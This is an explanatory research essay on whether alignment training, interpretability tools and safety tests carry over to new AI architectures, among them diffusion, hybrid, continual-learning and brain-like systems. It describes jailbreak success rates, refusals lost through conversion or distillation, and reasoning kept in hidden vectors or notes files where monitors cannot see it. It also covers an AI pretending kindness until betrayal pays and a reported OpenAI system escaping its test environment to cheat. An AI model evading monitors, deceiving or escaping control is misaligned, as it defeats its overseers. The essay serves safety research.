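An interpretability tool can run on a new architecture and produce plausible output that doesn't reflect how the model works. Sparse autoencoders have this problem even on transformers. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computation. The features a researcher could read therefore left out much of what the model used.

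Plausible feature labels aren't enough to show that an interpretability tool works on a new architecture either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a paper that states its finding in its title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Good scores on such metrics would mean little for a new architecture unless an untrained copy of the same model scored worse.

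A stronger check is to change the model as the reading suggests and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's name swaps passed this test more than 95% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool produced a description of Claude planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", converted both versions of the description back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. They suspect the other attempts failed because the plan is spread over several tokens, matters more at another layer, or is imperfectly reconstructed.

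Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether a tool finds it. Paulo and colleagues did this with the models that gave wrong answers for Bob. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the text descriptions were better at finding the cause of its misalignment. Because researchers know what the planted fault is, the same test would work on a hybrid or diffusion model whose normal workings nobody yet understands. But a tool that finds planted faults might still miss one that arose by itself during training.

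## Alignment training and behavioural testing on new architectures

Interpretability tools have to fit a model's internal parts, but preference training needs only the model's answers, weights it can adjust and, usually, the probability that the model would give a particular answer. Transformers and recurrent models provide this probability with little extra computation, but for diffusion language models it can only be estimated.

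### The probability of a whole answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a form of preference training that skips the separate reward model. Each training example is a prompt x with two answers, one that people preferred (y_w) and one that they rejected (y_l). The loss for one example is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ),

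where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. At the start the two copies are identical, so the square bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely and the rejected one a seventh as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.48.

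The loss depends on the model only through the probabilities of whole answers. In a left-to-right model, as *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out, each one is a product over the answer's tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

DPO uses the probability a model gives an answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for example, has a probability of 0.36. This calculation does not depend on attention, so DPO needs no redesign for Mamba or a hybrid. Many forms of reinforcement learning use the same probabilities, and developers already apply reinforcement learning to large hybrids. *CLASP* (2026) credits reinforcement learning, along with the architecture, for the strong results of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models on tasks that require acting over many steps.

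A diffusion model has no single product of this kind because it can fill the blanks in many orders. Suppose the answer has two tokens and the model fills one blank at a time in random order. Starting with the left token might give 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and starting with the right one 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability of the answer is the average, 0.25. But a 20-token answer has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many to check.

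Researchers therefore estimate the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which averages the logarithms instead. In the example, the average of log 0.4 and log 0.1 is −1.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2. The average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, so the ELBO never exceeds the true log-probability. To estimate it, researchers blank out a random part of the answer, run the model once, add up the log-probabilities of the missing tokens and scale the total up to the full length. If 40 of 100 tokens are blank, for example, they multiply the total by 2.5. Repeating this with different blanks makes the estimate more accurate.

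If the model were perfectly consistent, every order would give the same product and the ELBO would equal the true log-probability. Researchers disagree about how large the gap between the two is in real models. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) cites earlier work that found it negligible in well-trained models. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang et al., 2026) calls it non-negligible and cites cases where it damaged training.

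### Preference training on diffusion models

LLaDA is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained its chat version on 350,000 preference pairs, with the ELBO in place of each log-probability in the DPO loss. The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, scored higher on all nine tests they reported, including these:

| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 83.3 |
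| HumanEval (programming) | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.2 | 7.3 |

The main difficulty was noise in the estimates. Each DPO example needs four estimates, one for each answer under each copy of the model, and even if they are right on average, their errors don't cancel out in the loss. Suppose the number inside σ should be 0, which gives a loss of 0.69, but the estimates make it 2 half the time and −2 the other half. The average loss is then 1.13.

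Zhu and colleagues reduced the noise by using eight blanked versions of each answer instead of one, and by giving both copies of the model the same versions. Going from one version to eight cut the variance of the estimated score from 44 to 1 and raised the GSM8K result from 80.1 to 83.3. It also made training take about eight times as much computation, though still less than 0.5% of what pretraining had needed. However, less noise didn't always improve results. With four versions, giving each copy different blanks increased the variance from 2.2 to 2,184, yet most test scores fell only slightly and the Arena-Hard score rose.

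The method also works on larger models. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) converts left-to-right transformers into diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters, trains them to follow instructions, and then applies DPO with 1.5 million preference pairs. It uses only one blanked version per estimate, which Zhu and colleagues had found to be much noisier. The smaller model still averaged 64.3 across the tests, close to the 65.8 of its left-to-right counterpart. These scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much DPO contributed. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of estimate to learn from answers that don't come in pairs.

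Reinforcement learning is harder to adapt. It typically compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the version that generated the answer. Tang and colleagues point out that, besides the gap, the ELBO gets this comparison wrong because it assumes random blanks, whereas a diffusion model usually fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Training therefore improves a slightly different model from the one that generates the answers.

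Their method, GDSD, avoids the probability of the whole answer. It blanks out part of an answer y that the model has written, leaving a partial text m, and trains the model towards the target

log p_target(y|m) = log p_old(y|m) + ψA(y) − constant,

where A(y) is how far the answer's reward was above average and ψ sets the strength of the correction. (The full version also keeps the model close to a fixed reference.) The model becomes more likely to fill the blanks as it did in good answers and less likely to fill them as it did in bad ones. Compared with the best earlier ELBO-based methods, GDSD raised accuracy by up to 19.6 points on planning tasks with the model Dream-7B, but by only 0.6 to 5 points with LLaDA.

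Other teams have found different solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) treats each round of filling blanks as a separate decision and estimates how much it contributed to the reward. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) kept the ELBO but computed it for many blocks of text in parallel, which made reinforcement learning practical on long texts.

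The method of preference training has carried over to diffusion models, with a new estimator replacing the exact probability. But nearly all the evidence concerns ability, and a model could do well on ability tests and still help with a harmful request. The methods listed in the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), such as d1, ESPO and MAPG, mostly target mathematics, code and planning. Even the "Agent & Alignment" category in *LLaDA2.0* tests only instruction following and the use of software tools.

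### Refusals after conversion

Researchers can convert a transformer that has already had alignment training into another architecture. The converted model keeps much of the original's ability, but it is less clear whether it still refuses harmful requests. There appears to be no published study comparing how often an aligned transformer and its converted version refuse the same harmful requests.

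In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 models into hybrids with only 2.3 billion tokens of training, and they warn that the conversion may weaken the alignment the original models gained in post-training. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) describes another conversion method and says that any converted model would need the usual safety evaluation before release. Some developers repeat part of the alignment training after the conversion. For example, a recipe called Priming includes a stage of instruction alignment, according to *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026).

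Conversion could plausibly cause a model to lose its refusals. Goldstein and colleagues trained their converted models on general web text, which contains few harmful requests followed by polite refusals. A converted model could therefore match the original closely on average but still respond differently to harmful requests. Reasoning suffered in a similar way when they converted a reasoning model using web text alone. The model got stuck in repetitive loops, which stopped once they made reasoning examples 10% of the training text. Adding refusals to the training text might preserve them in the same way.

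Other evidence suggests that refusals could survive conversion. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments on two pairs of models, each with one aligned and one unaligned model. Copying the aligned model's MLP weights into the unaligned one restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying its attention weights. Conversions usually keep the MLPs, so most of what produces refusals might remain. However, copying more aligned layers sometimes made refusals rarer, so an MLP may not work the same way next to a layer it wasn't trained with. Goldstein and colleagues also had to keep adjusting the MLPs during conversion, because freezing them hurt performance.

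The closest thing to a direct test comes from diffusion models initialised with a transformer's weights. Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, found that these models inherit many of the neurons involved in the original transformer's refusals. However, this does not show that the converted models refuse as reliably as the originals.

Distillation can easily weaken refusals even when the teacher and student are both transformers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three student models learned from the answers of a safer teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to make them harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers. All three became easier to manipulate. The success rate of these attacks rose from 5.0% to about 20% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.6% for Qwen3-8B, and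 from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks also weakened refusals in several model families. Tests of distilled models can easily miss this because they usually cover only ability, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes.

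Distillation can also pass refusals from teacher to student. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. In one example, when a user asked for tools that collect email addresses, the original student listed some. After 250 training steps it apologised but gave the information, and after 1,000 steps it refused. The result seems to depend on what the student trains on.

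Testing a conversion directly would take few resources. A researcher could give the same harmful and harmless requests to the original transformer, the converted model, and a copy of the original trained on the same extra text with its architecture unchanged. If refusals fell as much in the copy as in the converted model, the likely cause would be the extra training rather than the new architecture.

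### When reasoning leaves the page

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers can read these steps, or have another model read them, to look for signs of deception or a harmful plan. The architecture partly determines how much they can learn this way.

A transformer's layers limit how many steps it can carry out in a row before writing a token, which makes long reasoning easier to monitor. Suppose a problem takes 400 such steps and each layer can do one. A model with 40 layers needs ten passes, so it has to write at least nine intermediate tokens before the answer. A model that runs the same 40 layers ten times before each token could solve the problem without writing anything first. The transformer's limit doesn't ensure that the intermediate tokens are an honest or even understandable account of the reasoning, and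 it doesn't affect shorter reasoning, which can happen entirely within the layers.

In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues compare how much information a model can carry from one reasoning step to the next using written tokens or hidden vectors. A written token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one word from a vocabulary of about 33,000. A hidden vector of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. A model probably uses only part of this capacity, but the comparison shows why developers might want models to reason in vectors. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning would be harder to interpret, since the steps may not correspond to anything a person could put into words.

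Without written steps, a monitor has no text to search for a suspicious plan. Researchers also can't rewrite one step and see whether the answer changes, which is a simple way to check whether the model relied on it. They could change a hidden vector instead, but they would first need to know what the vector meant. Tools that translate activations into text could partly replace the written steps, though their descriptions can contain false details.

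Other architectures fall between these extremes. A hybrid can sometimes track in its hidden state what a transformer would have to write down. A diffusion model produces readable text, but it can fill in the conclusion before the argument that appears above it. Someone reading the finished text could easily mistake a justification written after the answer for the reason behind it. Saving the partly filled text after each pass would at least show the order in which the words appeared.

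### What a behavioural score means

Behavioural tests don't have these problems because they need only inputs and outputs. A set of harmful requests and software to grade the replies can test almost any model that takes and returns text, even if only its developer knows the architecture. A few tests need changes. For example, some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model gives to each answer, which a diffusion model has to estimate.

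A safety test score may not mean the same thing on a different kind of model. Developers have refined these tests largely by looking for failures in transformers, so a new architecture could do well on them and still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. *DiffuGuard* (2025) reports that the diffusion model Dream gave harmful answers in about 3% of cases on one safety test and in none on another, but in 99% of cases on two tests that target the way diffusion models fill in text. *CLASP* also describes weaknesses in state-space models that pure transformers don't share.

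One possible reason is that refusal training affects diffusion models differently. *A2D* (2025) cites evidence that simple refusal training in left-to-right models mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. That can be enough if the model always writes those tokens first, because the rest of the answer then continues the refusal. A diffusion model may write other parts of the answer first, so *A2D* proposes safety training that applies to any position and any stage of writing.

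A diffusion model's score also depends on how it generates its answers. When Dream filled the blanks in random order instead of starting with the tokens it was most confident about, its rate of harmful answers on one of the two specialised tests fell from 99% to 79%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77% to 71%. A test result therefore applies to a model with particular generation settings, and a developer who changes those settings to make the model faster would need to repeat the safety tests.

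Even a test that doesn't target a particular weakness may not be valid for a new architecture. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies transformers that flatter their users. It may work because transformers that learned from human text tend to describe their own behaviour accurately. A model that learned mainly from trial and error might give the same answers but behave quite differently. Researchers would need to check the questionnaire against the new model's behaviour in real conversations before relying on it.

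### How well alignment training generalises within one family

Alignment training often fails to generalise even within a single model, so if it fails to carry over to a new architecture, the architecture isn't necessarily the reason. Anthropic's work on its Claude models gives an idea of what to expect.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to give people advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave. Misbehaviour on this test fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score too, but not the results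 of separate audits.

In Anthropic's December 2026 update on its interpretability priorities, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carried over and others didn't. Together, these accounts suggest that the choice of training data can determine whether a lesson generalises, even when the architecture hardly changes. A fair test of a new architecture would therefore give it and a comparable transformer the same training, then compare how widely the lesson generalises in each.

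### Emergent misalignment across families

Jan Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated requests, for example by giving harmful advice. They called this "emergent misalignment". *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports that Edward Turner and colleagues later reproduced it in several model families and sizes. Insecure code isn't the only trigger. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a paper titled *Aesthetic preferences can cause emergent misalignment*.

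Syed gave four small models from different families the same training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then answered 115 prompts that had nothing to do with programming. The table shows how many of their answers contained code or references to insecure code:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3% | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 63% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3% | 43% |
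| Gemma-2-2B | 3% | 37% |

The change occurred in all four families, but it is weak evidence of misalignment. A model that puts code where it doesn't belong may have learned to write code all the time without becoming deceptive or hostile. For comparison, Syed trained another copy of Qwen on secure code and reports no difference between its average activations and those of the original model. That is suspicious, because training on any new data should change the activations at least slightly.

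Syed also looked for a direction in each model's activations that distinguished the model before training from the model after it. Out of 115 answers, subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number with stray code by 21 to 51. Directions carried over from another family sometimes worked nearly as well, but so did random directions, so these results don't show that the families share a representation of the change. The maps used to carry directions between models may have been too crude to reveal a shared representation. Syed seems to have fitted them on the same 115 prompts, whereas Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts to carry truthfulness and sentiment between families.

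All four models are transformers. No published study appears to have tested for emergent misalignment in a purely recurrent or diffusion model, so it is uncertain whether the finding would hold there. Miles Wang and colleagues found features in GPT-4o that correspond to misaligned personas. A model learns about many kinds of character from human writing, and their result suggests that training on insecure code may push it towards the kind who would write such code. If so, the effect should occur in any architecture that learns from similar text, but perhaps not in a system that never learned to imitate people.

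In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that a single direction in a model's activations affects refusal in separately trained transformers, state-space models, a recurrent RWKV model and a hybrid. They could transfer the direction from one kind of model to another with just a rotation, although the evidence was weaker for RWKV. The direction worked when they estimated it from a layer's new output, before that output was added to the running sum, and they had to find the right place to do this in each architecture.

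A similar experiment could test whether emergent misalignment depends on attention. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are closely matched, so a researcher could train both on insecure code and compare how often they give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

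## Arguments about AI systems unlike any yet tested

Nearly every AI model in the experiments so far is a neural network that learned by gradient descent, mostly from text or pictures that people made. Transformers, Mamba and diffusion models have different layers but share this background. One exception is the network that evolved to draw a skull. Its internals were quite unlike those of the network that learned the same picture by gradient descent. This suggests that the way a system learns may matter as much as its layers. For systems that learn in very different ways, there is little experimental evidence, so conclusions about them rest mostly on argument.

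| Proposed departure | How it would differ from today's models | Assumption it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | The model keeps learning after release | The model people use is the one that developers tested |
| Agency before world knowledge | The system learns to pursue goals first and learns about the world later | A model already has human concepts when developers shape its goals |
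| Brain-like reinforcement learning | Rewards build the system's behaviour from scratch | Training can pick out good behaviour that the model has already learned from people |
| Designs invented by AI | AI systems choose the architecture, perhaps even their own | Researchers know what the parts are and have time to adapt their tools |

### Models that keep learning after release

Of these systems, those that learn continually are the closest to current practice. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has updated a model on data from its users' sessions as often as every five hours.

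In most safety work, developers train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that continual learning merges training with deployment. A coding assistant that passed its tests in January could be a different system by June. Many alignment training techniques have the same problem because they assume a single static base model, according to the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025).

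*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three ways in which a model's values could change after release. Its work might reward bad habits, much as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. The model might notice that two of its goals conflict, decide which matters more, and save that conclusion. Finally, copies of a model that share a memory could pass values to one another. Safety training would no longer be the last stage of training, so later learning could undo it.

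The risk from continual learning depends on the kind of update. If the updates are small and the model stores them as readable text, a monitor can check them and developers can delete them. Changes to the weights are harder to inspect, but developers could repeat a little alignment training each day before redeploying the model. A model that keeps learning also starts from the version developers tested, so probes built for that version should work at first and fail only as the model drifts. The worry would look overstated if the original probes and test results still predicted a model's behaviour after a year of unrestricted weight updates.

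### Reusing tests and experiments

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Tim Hua argues that much alignment research on language models would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over were not a language model. Hua assumes that this AI is at least as capable as today's models but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do particular things.

Behavioural tests need no changes, and Hua thinks researchers could also rerun many experiments. For example, one team could train a hidden objective into the new system and see whether another team can find it. Researchers could also put the system in environments where cheating earns a reward, then check whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. The results might differ from those on language models, but researchers would already know which questions to ask.

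Hua also expects some interpretability methods to carry over, especially those that split a model's activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. One reason is that a general system needs only a little of its knowledge for any given task. This reason doesn't depend on architecture, but it implies only that a sparse description should exist, not that researchers will find the right one. Even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features. Hua's other main reason is that different AIs may learn similar representations, so researchers could translate an unfamiliar system's activity into a language model's concepts. This is less certain for a system that never learned from text, since even the representations of vision and language models match mostly on broad categories.

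The best objection, which Hua also raises, is that a different kind of AI might generalise differently. Familiar tests might then give misleading results, and research on written reasoning would be little use if the system didn't write its reasoning down. Hua's view would be hard to defend if audits that predict how language models behave in real use repeatedly failed to predict how a new kind of system behaves.

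### Using today's models to align their successors

Existing models might help align a new system even if existing alignment methods don't work on it. Hua suggests that aligned language models could monitor the new system, take part in its training, and do some of the necessary alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* extends this idea to successive generations of AI. AI systems that match human researchers could do more alignment research in a few months than the field has done so far. Much like human researchers now, they would first have to build a slightly more capable successor that can still be trusted, and that successor would then do the same.

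Every step in the chain has to succeed. If each step had an independent 95% chance of success, a ten-step chain would succeed only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Better research might improve the odds at later steps, but a model that overlooks a flaw in itself might also overlook it in its successor.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, raises a different problem in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Suppose an AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, and a weaker but trusted AI has to check one in a thousand of its decisions. Each decision depends on what the stronger AI has learned in those months, so checking even a few could take almost as much work as redoing the project. Learning all that might also change the weaker AI's values. This objection is strongest for judgements like business strategy, since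 a monitor wouldn't need six months of background to see that an AI shouldn't copy its weights to an outside server.

Another worry is that helpful models would also help careless developers build new systems faster. Hua considers this much the same as the existing concern that alignment research speeds up AI progress.

Developers could test indirect transfer before relying on it. They could hide a fault in a model with an unfamiliar design, then ask a trusted language model to find and remove it. Repeated failures would count against the plan, and false reports of success would be worse.

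### Understanding a second alien mind

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, isn't too worried about methods that work on only one architecture. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that produces fluent English, or how even GPT-2 does it. Heimersheim expects the first such model to be much harder to explain than the second, as would be true of alien minds.

The work on Mamba gives this some support, since researchers who knew the induction circuit from transformers knew what to look for. But that circuit is very simple, and nobody has yet explained a whole language model, so there is no complete explanation to compare a second one with.

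The main reply is that language models may not lead to the most powerful AI, in which case researchers who understood them would understand only a weaker system. Heimersheim concedes a similar point about image models, which seem significantly less capable than language models. Understanding a simpler mind may not help much with a more complex one. A possible answer is that safety requires only one well-understood model at each level of ability, as long as developers agree to use it, which they might not if a rival model were cheaper or faster.

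Heimersheim's claim will be easy to test once somebody has explained how a first model works. The claim would be wrong if the same researchers needed just as long to explain an equally capable model of a different design.

### Structures that don't stay fixed

MoSSAIC, a project on managing AI risks "in a substrate-sensitive manner", is more pessimistic. Here "substrate" means whatever a system runs on, from its architecture to its hardware. MoSSAIC argues that interpretability makes two assumptions: that a model's structure will stay stable enough for existing tools to keep working, and that this structure is a reliable guide to whether the model is safe.

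Both assumptions could fail without any change of architecture. If a probe detects planning inside a model, and developers then give the model a notes file and access to other programs, the model could keep most of its plan in the file, where the probe can't detect it. Several models can also share a harmful task. In 2024 Jones and colleagues showed that people could get code with security holes by combining two models. The stronger, safer model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker one did the simple malicious parts.

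Designs made by machines could be even stranger. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a programmable chip to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the resulting circuit would have looked useless to an engineer who had only the wiring diagram, because they had no connection to the path between input and output. Yet the circuit didn't work properly without them, because it relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts of the chip.

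So far, though, researchers have adapted their tools to new architectures rather than started again. The hidden-attention and attribution methods for Mamba both began as transformer methods, and MoSSAIC accepts that the shifts to date have been minor. AI could also help adapt the tools, although it could speed up the redesigns just as much. MoSSAIC's pessimism would look misplaced if AI systems redesigned a leading model several times and researchers got their tools working again before each release.

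### Brain-like AI

Byrnes makes the most detailed case that a new kind of AI would need different alignment work. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he uses the human brain as proof that a more powerful learning algorithm is possible. People invented farming, science and computers with much the same brains their ancestors had on the African savannah, and nobody supplied them with training data. Byrnes thinks language models will never make such open-ended progress, and that someone will eventually discover an algorithm that can. He expects it to be more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play games, than a chatbot. Such a system learns a model of the world, uses it to consider plans, and chooses between them by predicting how much reward each will bring.

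The argument about alignment, in *Foom & Doom 2*, begins with where a system's abilities come from. A language model learns to predict what a person would write and then writes it, so it picks up human kindness along with other human habits. Preference training only has to favour some of these habits over others. Byrnes illustrates this with invented figures for a model's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof:

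| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After preference training | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

The model's chance of finding the proof doubles about 164 times during training, and 156 of those doublings come from learning to predict text. But counting doublings favours Byrnes's conclusion, because many of the early ones only get the model to write sensible text, while the last eight take it from almost never finding the proof to often finding it.

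A brain-like AI would learn from people differently. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. The AI would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it wouldn't want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Similarly, it could learn exactly what hurts people without caring whether they get hurt. Its wants would come from its reward function, the code that scores what happens. If that code penalised lies whenever the developers detected them, the AI might learn only to avoid getting caught.

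Language models can also exploit flaws in a reward, but developers limit this by keeping the model close to what it learned from human text. Byrnes thinks that wouldn't work for a brain-like AI, because all its abilities would come from reinforcement. He therefore studies how the brain produces compassion and the desire to follow norms. According to *My AGI safety research*, he spent 2025 trying to apply this knowledge to alignment.

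This argument is about motives rather than representations. A brain-like AI might represent honesty in a way that a probe could find, just as a chess program trained to win and one trained to lose would both represent threats to the queen. Researchers could also run Hua's behavioural tests on it. Byrnes disagrees with Hua about what a good score would mean, because he expects such an AI to pretend to be kind until it could gain by betraying people.

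A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) replies that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning makes it more capable. If it could also imitate the way people learn and invent, it might not need a ruthless search for results. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box. To make scientific progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks that the only method that would work for that long is selecting ideas by their results, and that this would gradually dilute what the models had learned from people.

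Byrnes's low expectations of language models have proved less accurate. In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, he said he no longer described their progress as a "plateau" and admitted some surprise at what they could do, but maintained that they struggle with problems far from their training data.

Byrnes's argument implies that language models will become more ruthless if reinforcement learning is what takes them beyond human knowledge. Hua describes an OpenAI system that escaped its test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This is consistent with Byrnes's argument, but a single case can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

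It would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view if language models made the kind of progress he describes in the sealed box without becoming ruthless. It would also be strong evidence against his view if a capable reinforcement learner, trained without human data or a specially designed reward, treated people well even when it could gain by harming them and had no reason to think anyone was watching.

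### Whether caring is a convergent solution

A more hopeful argument is based on birds and mammals, which evolved extensive parental care separately. Many species in both groups also form lasting relationships. If caring evolved twice, the mechanism may be simple, and researchers might be able to work out what the two versions have in common and build it into AI.

A bolder version of the argument is that intelligence tends to produce care by itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that we model others with the same brain circuits we use to model ourselves, because that is efficient, and that empathy emerges as a result. Byrnes replies that understanding a mind doesn't require caring about it; hunters, for example, use what they know about an animal's mind to kill it.

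The octopus is also a problem for the bolder version, because it shows that an animal can become fairly intelligent without becoming caring. Octopuses behave flexibly and have large brains, but they mostly live alone, often eat one another and don't raise their young. Mothers of many species guard their eggs, then die around the time the eggs hatch. Octopuses have a chemical relative of oxytocin, a hormone that helps mammals bond with their young, but they don't seem to use it for that. Sutskever could answer that octopuses may not model other minds much, since there is no experimental evidence that they understand what others see or think.

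The octopus doesn't refute the modest version, but the similarity between birds and mammals is weaker evidence than it looks. Both inherited a hormone related to oxytocin and much of the lower forebrain, so parental care may have evolved from some of the same parts in both. Natural selection also favored parental care in both groups because many of their young die without it. An AI model in training has no young to protect. Developers could reward it for caring, but the care would come from their choice of reward, not from a general tendency of intelligent systems.

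Parental care is also selective. Many birds and mammals kill the young of others while looking after their own. An AI with the same instinct might protect its own copies and be indifferent to people.

Byrnes partly agrees that the mechanism is simple. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he guesses that the human genome specifies compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. But researchers would still have to work out what those lines are, which nobody has done yet.

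Neuroscientists could test the modest version by comparing how parental care works in the brains of birds and mammals. If the mechanisms had little in common, there would be no shared mechanism to copy. If they matched because both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor, they might still be useful to copy, but the match would not be evidence that separate lineages converge on caring.
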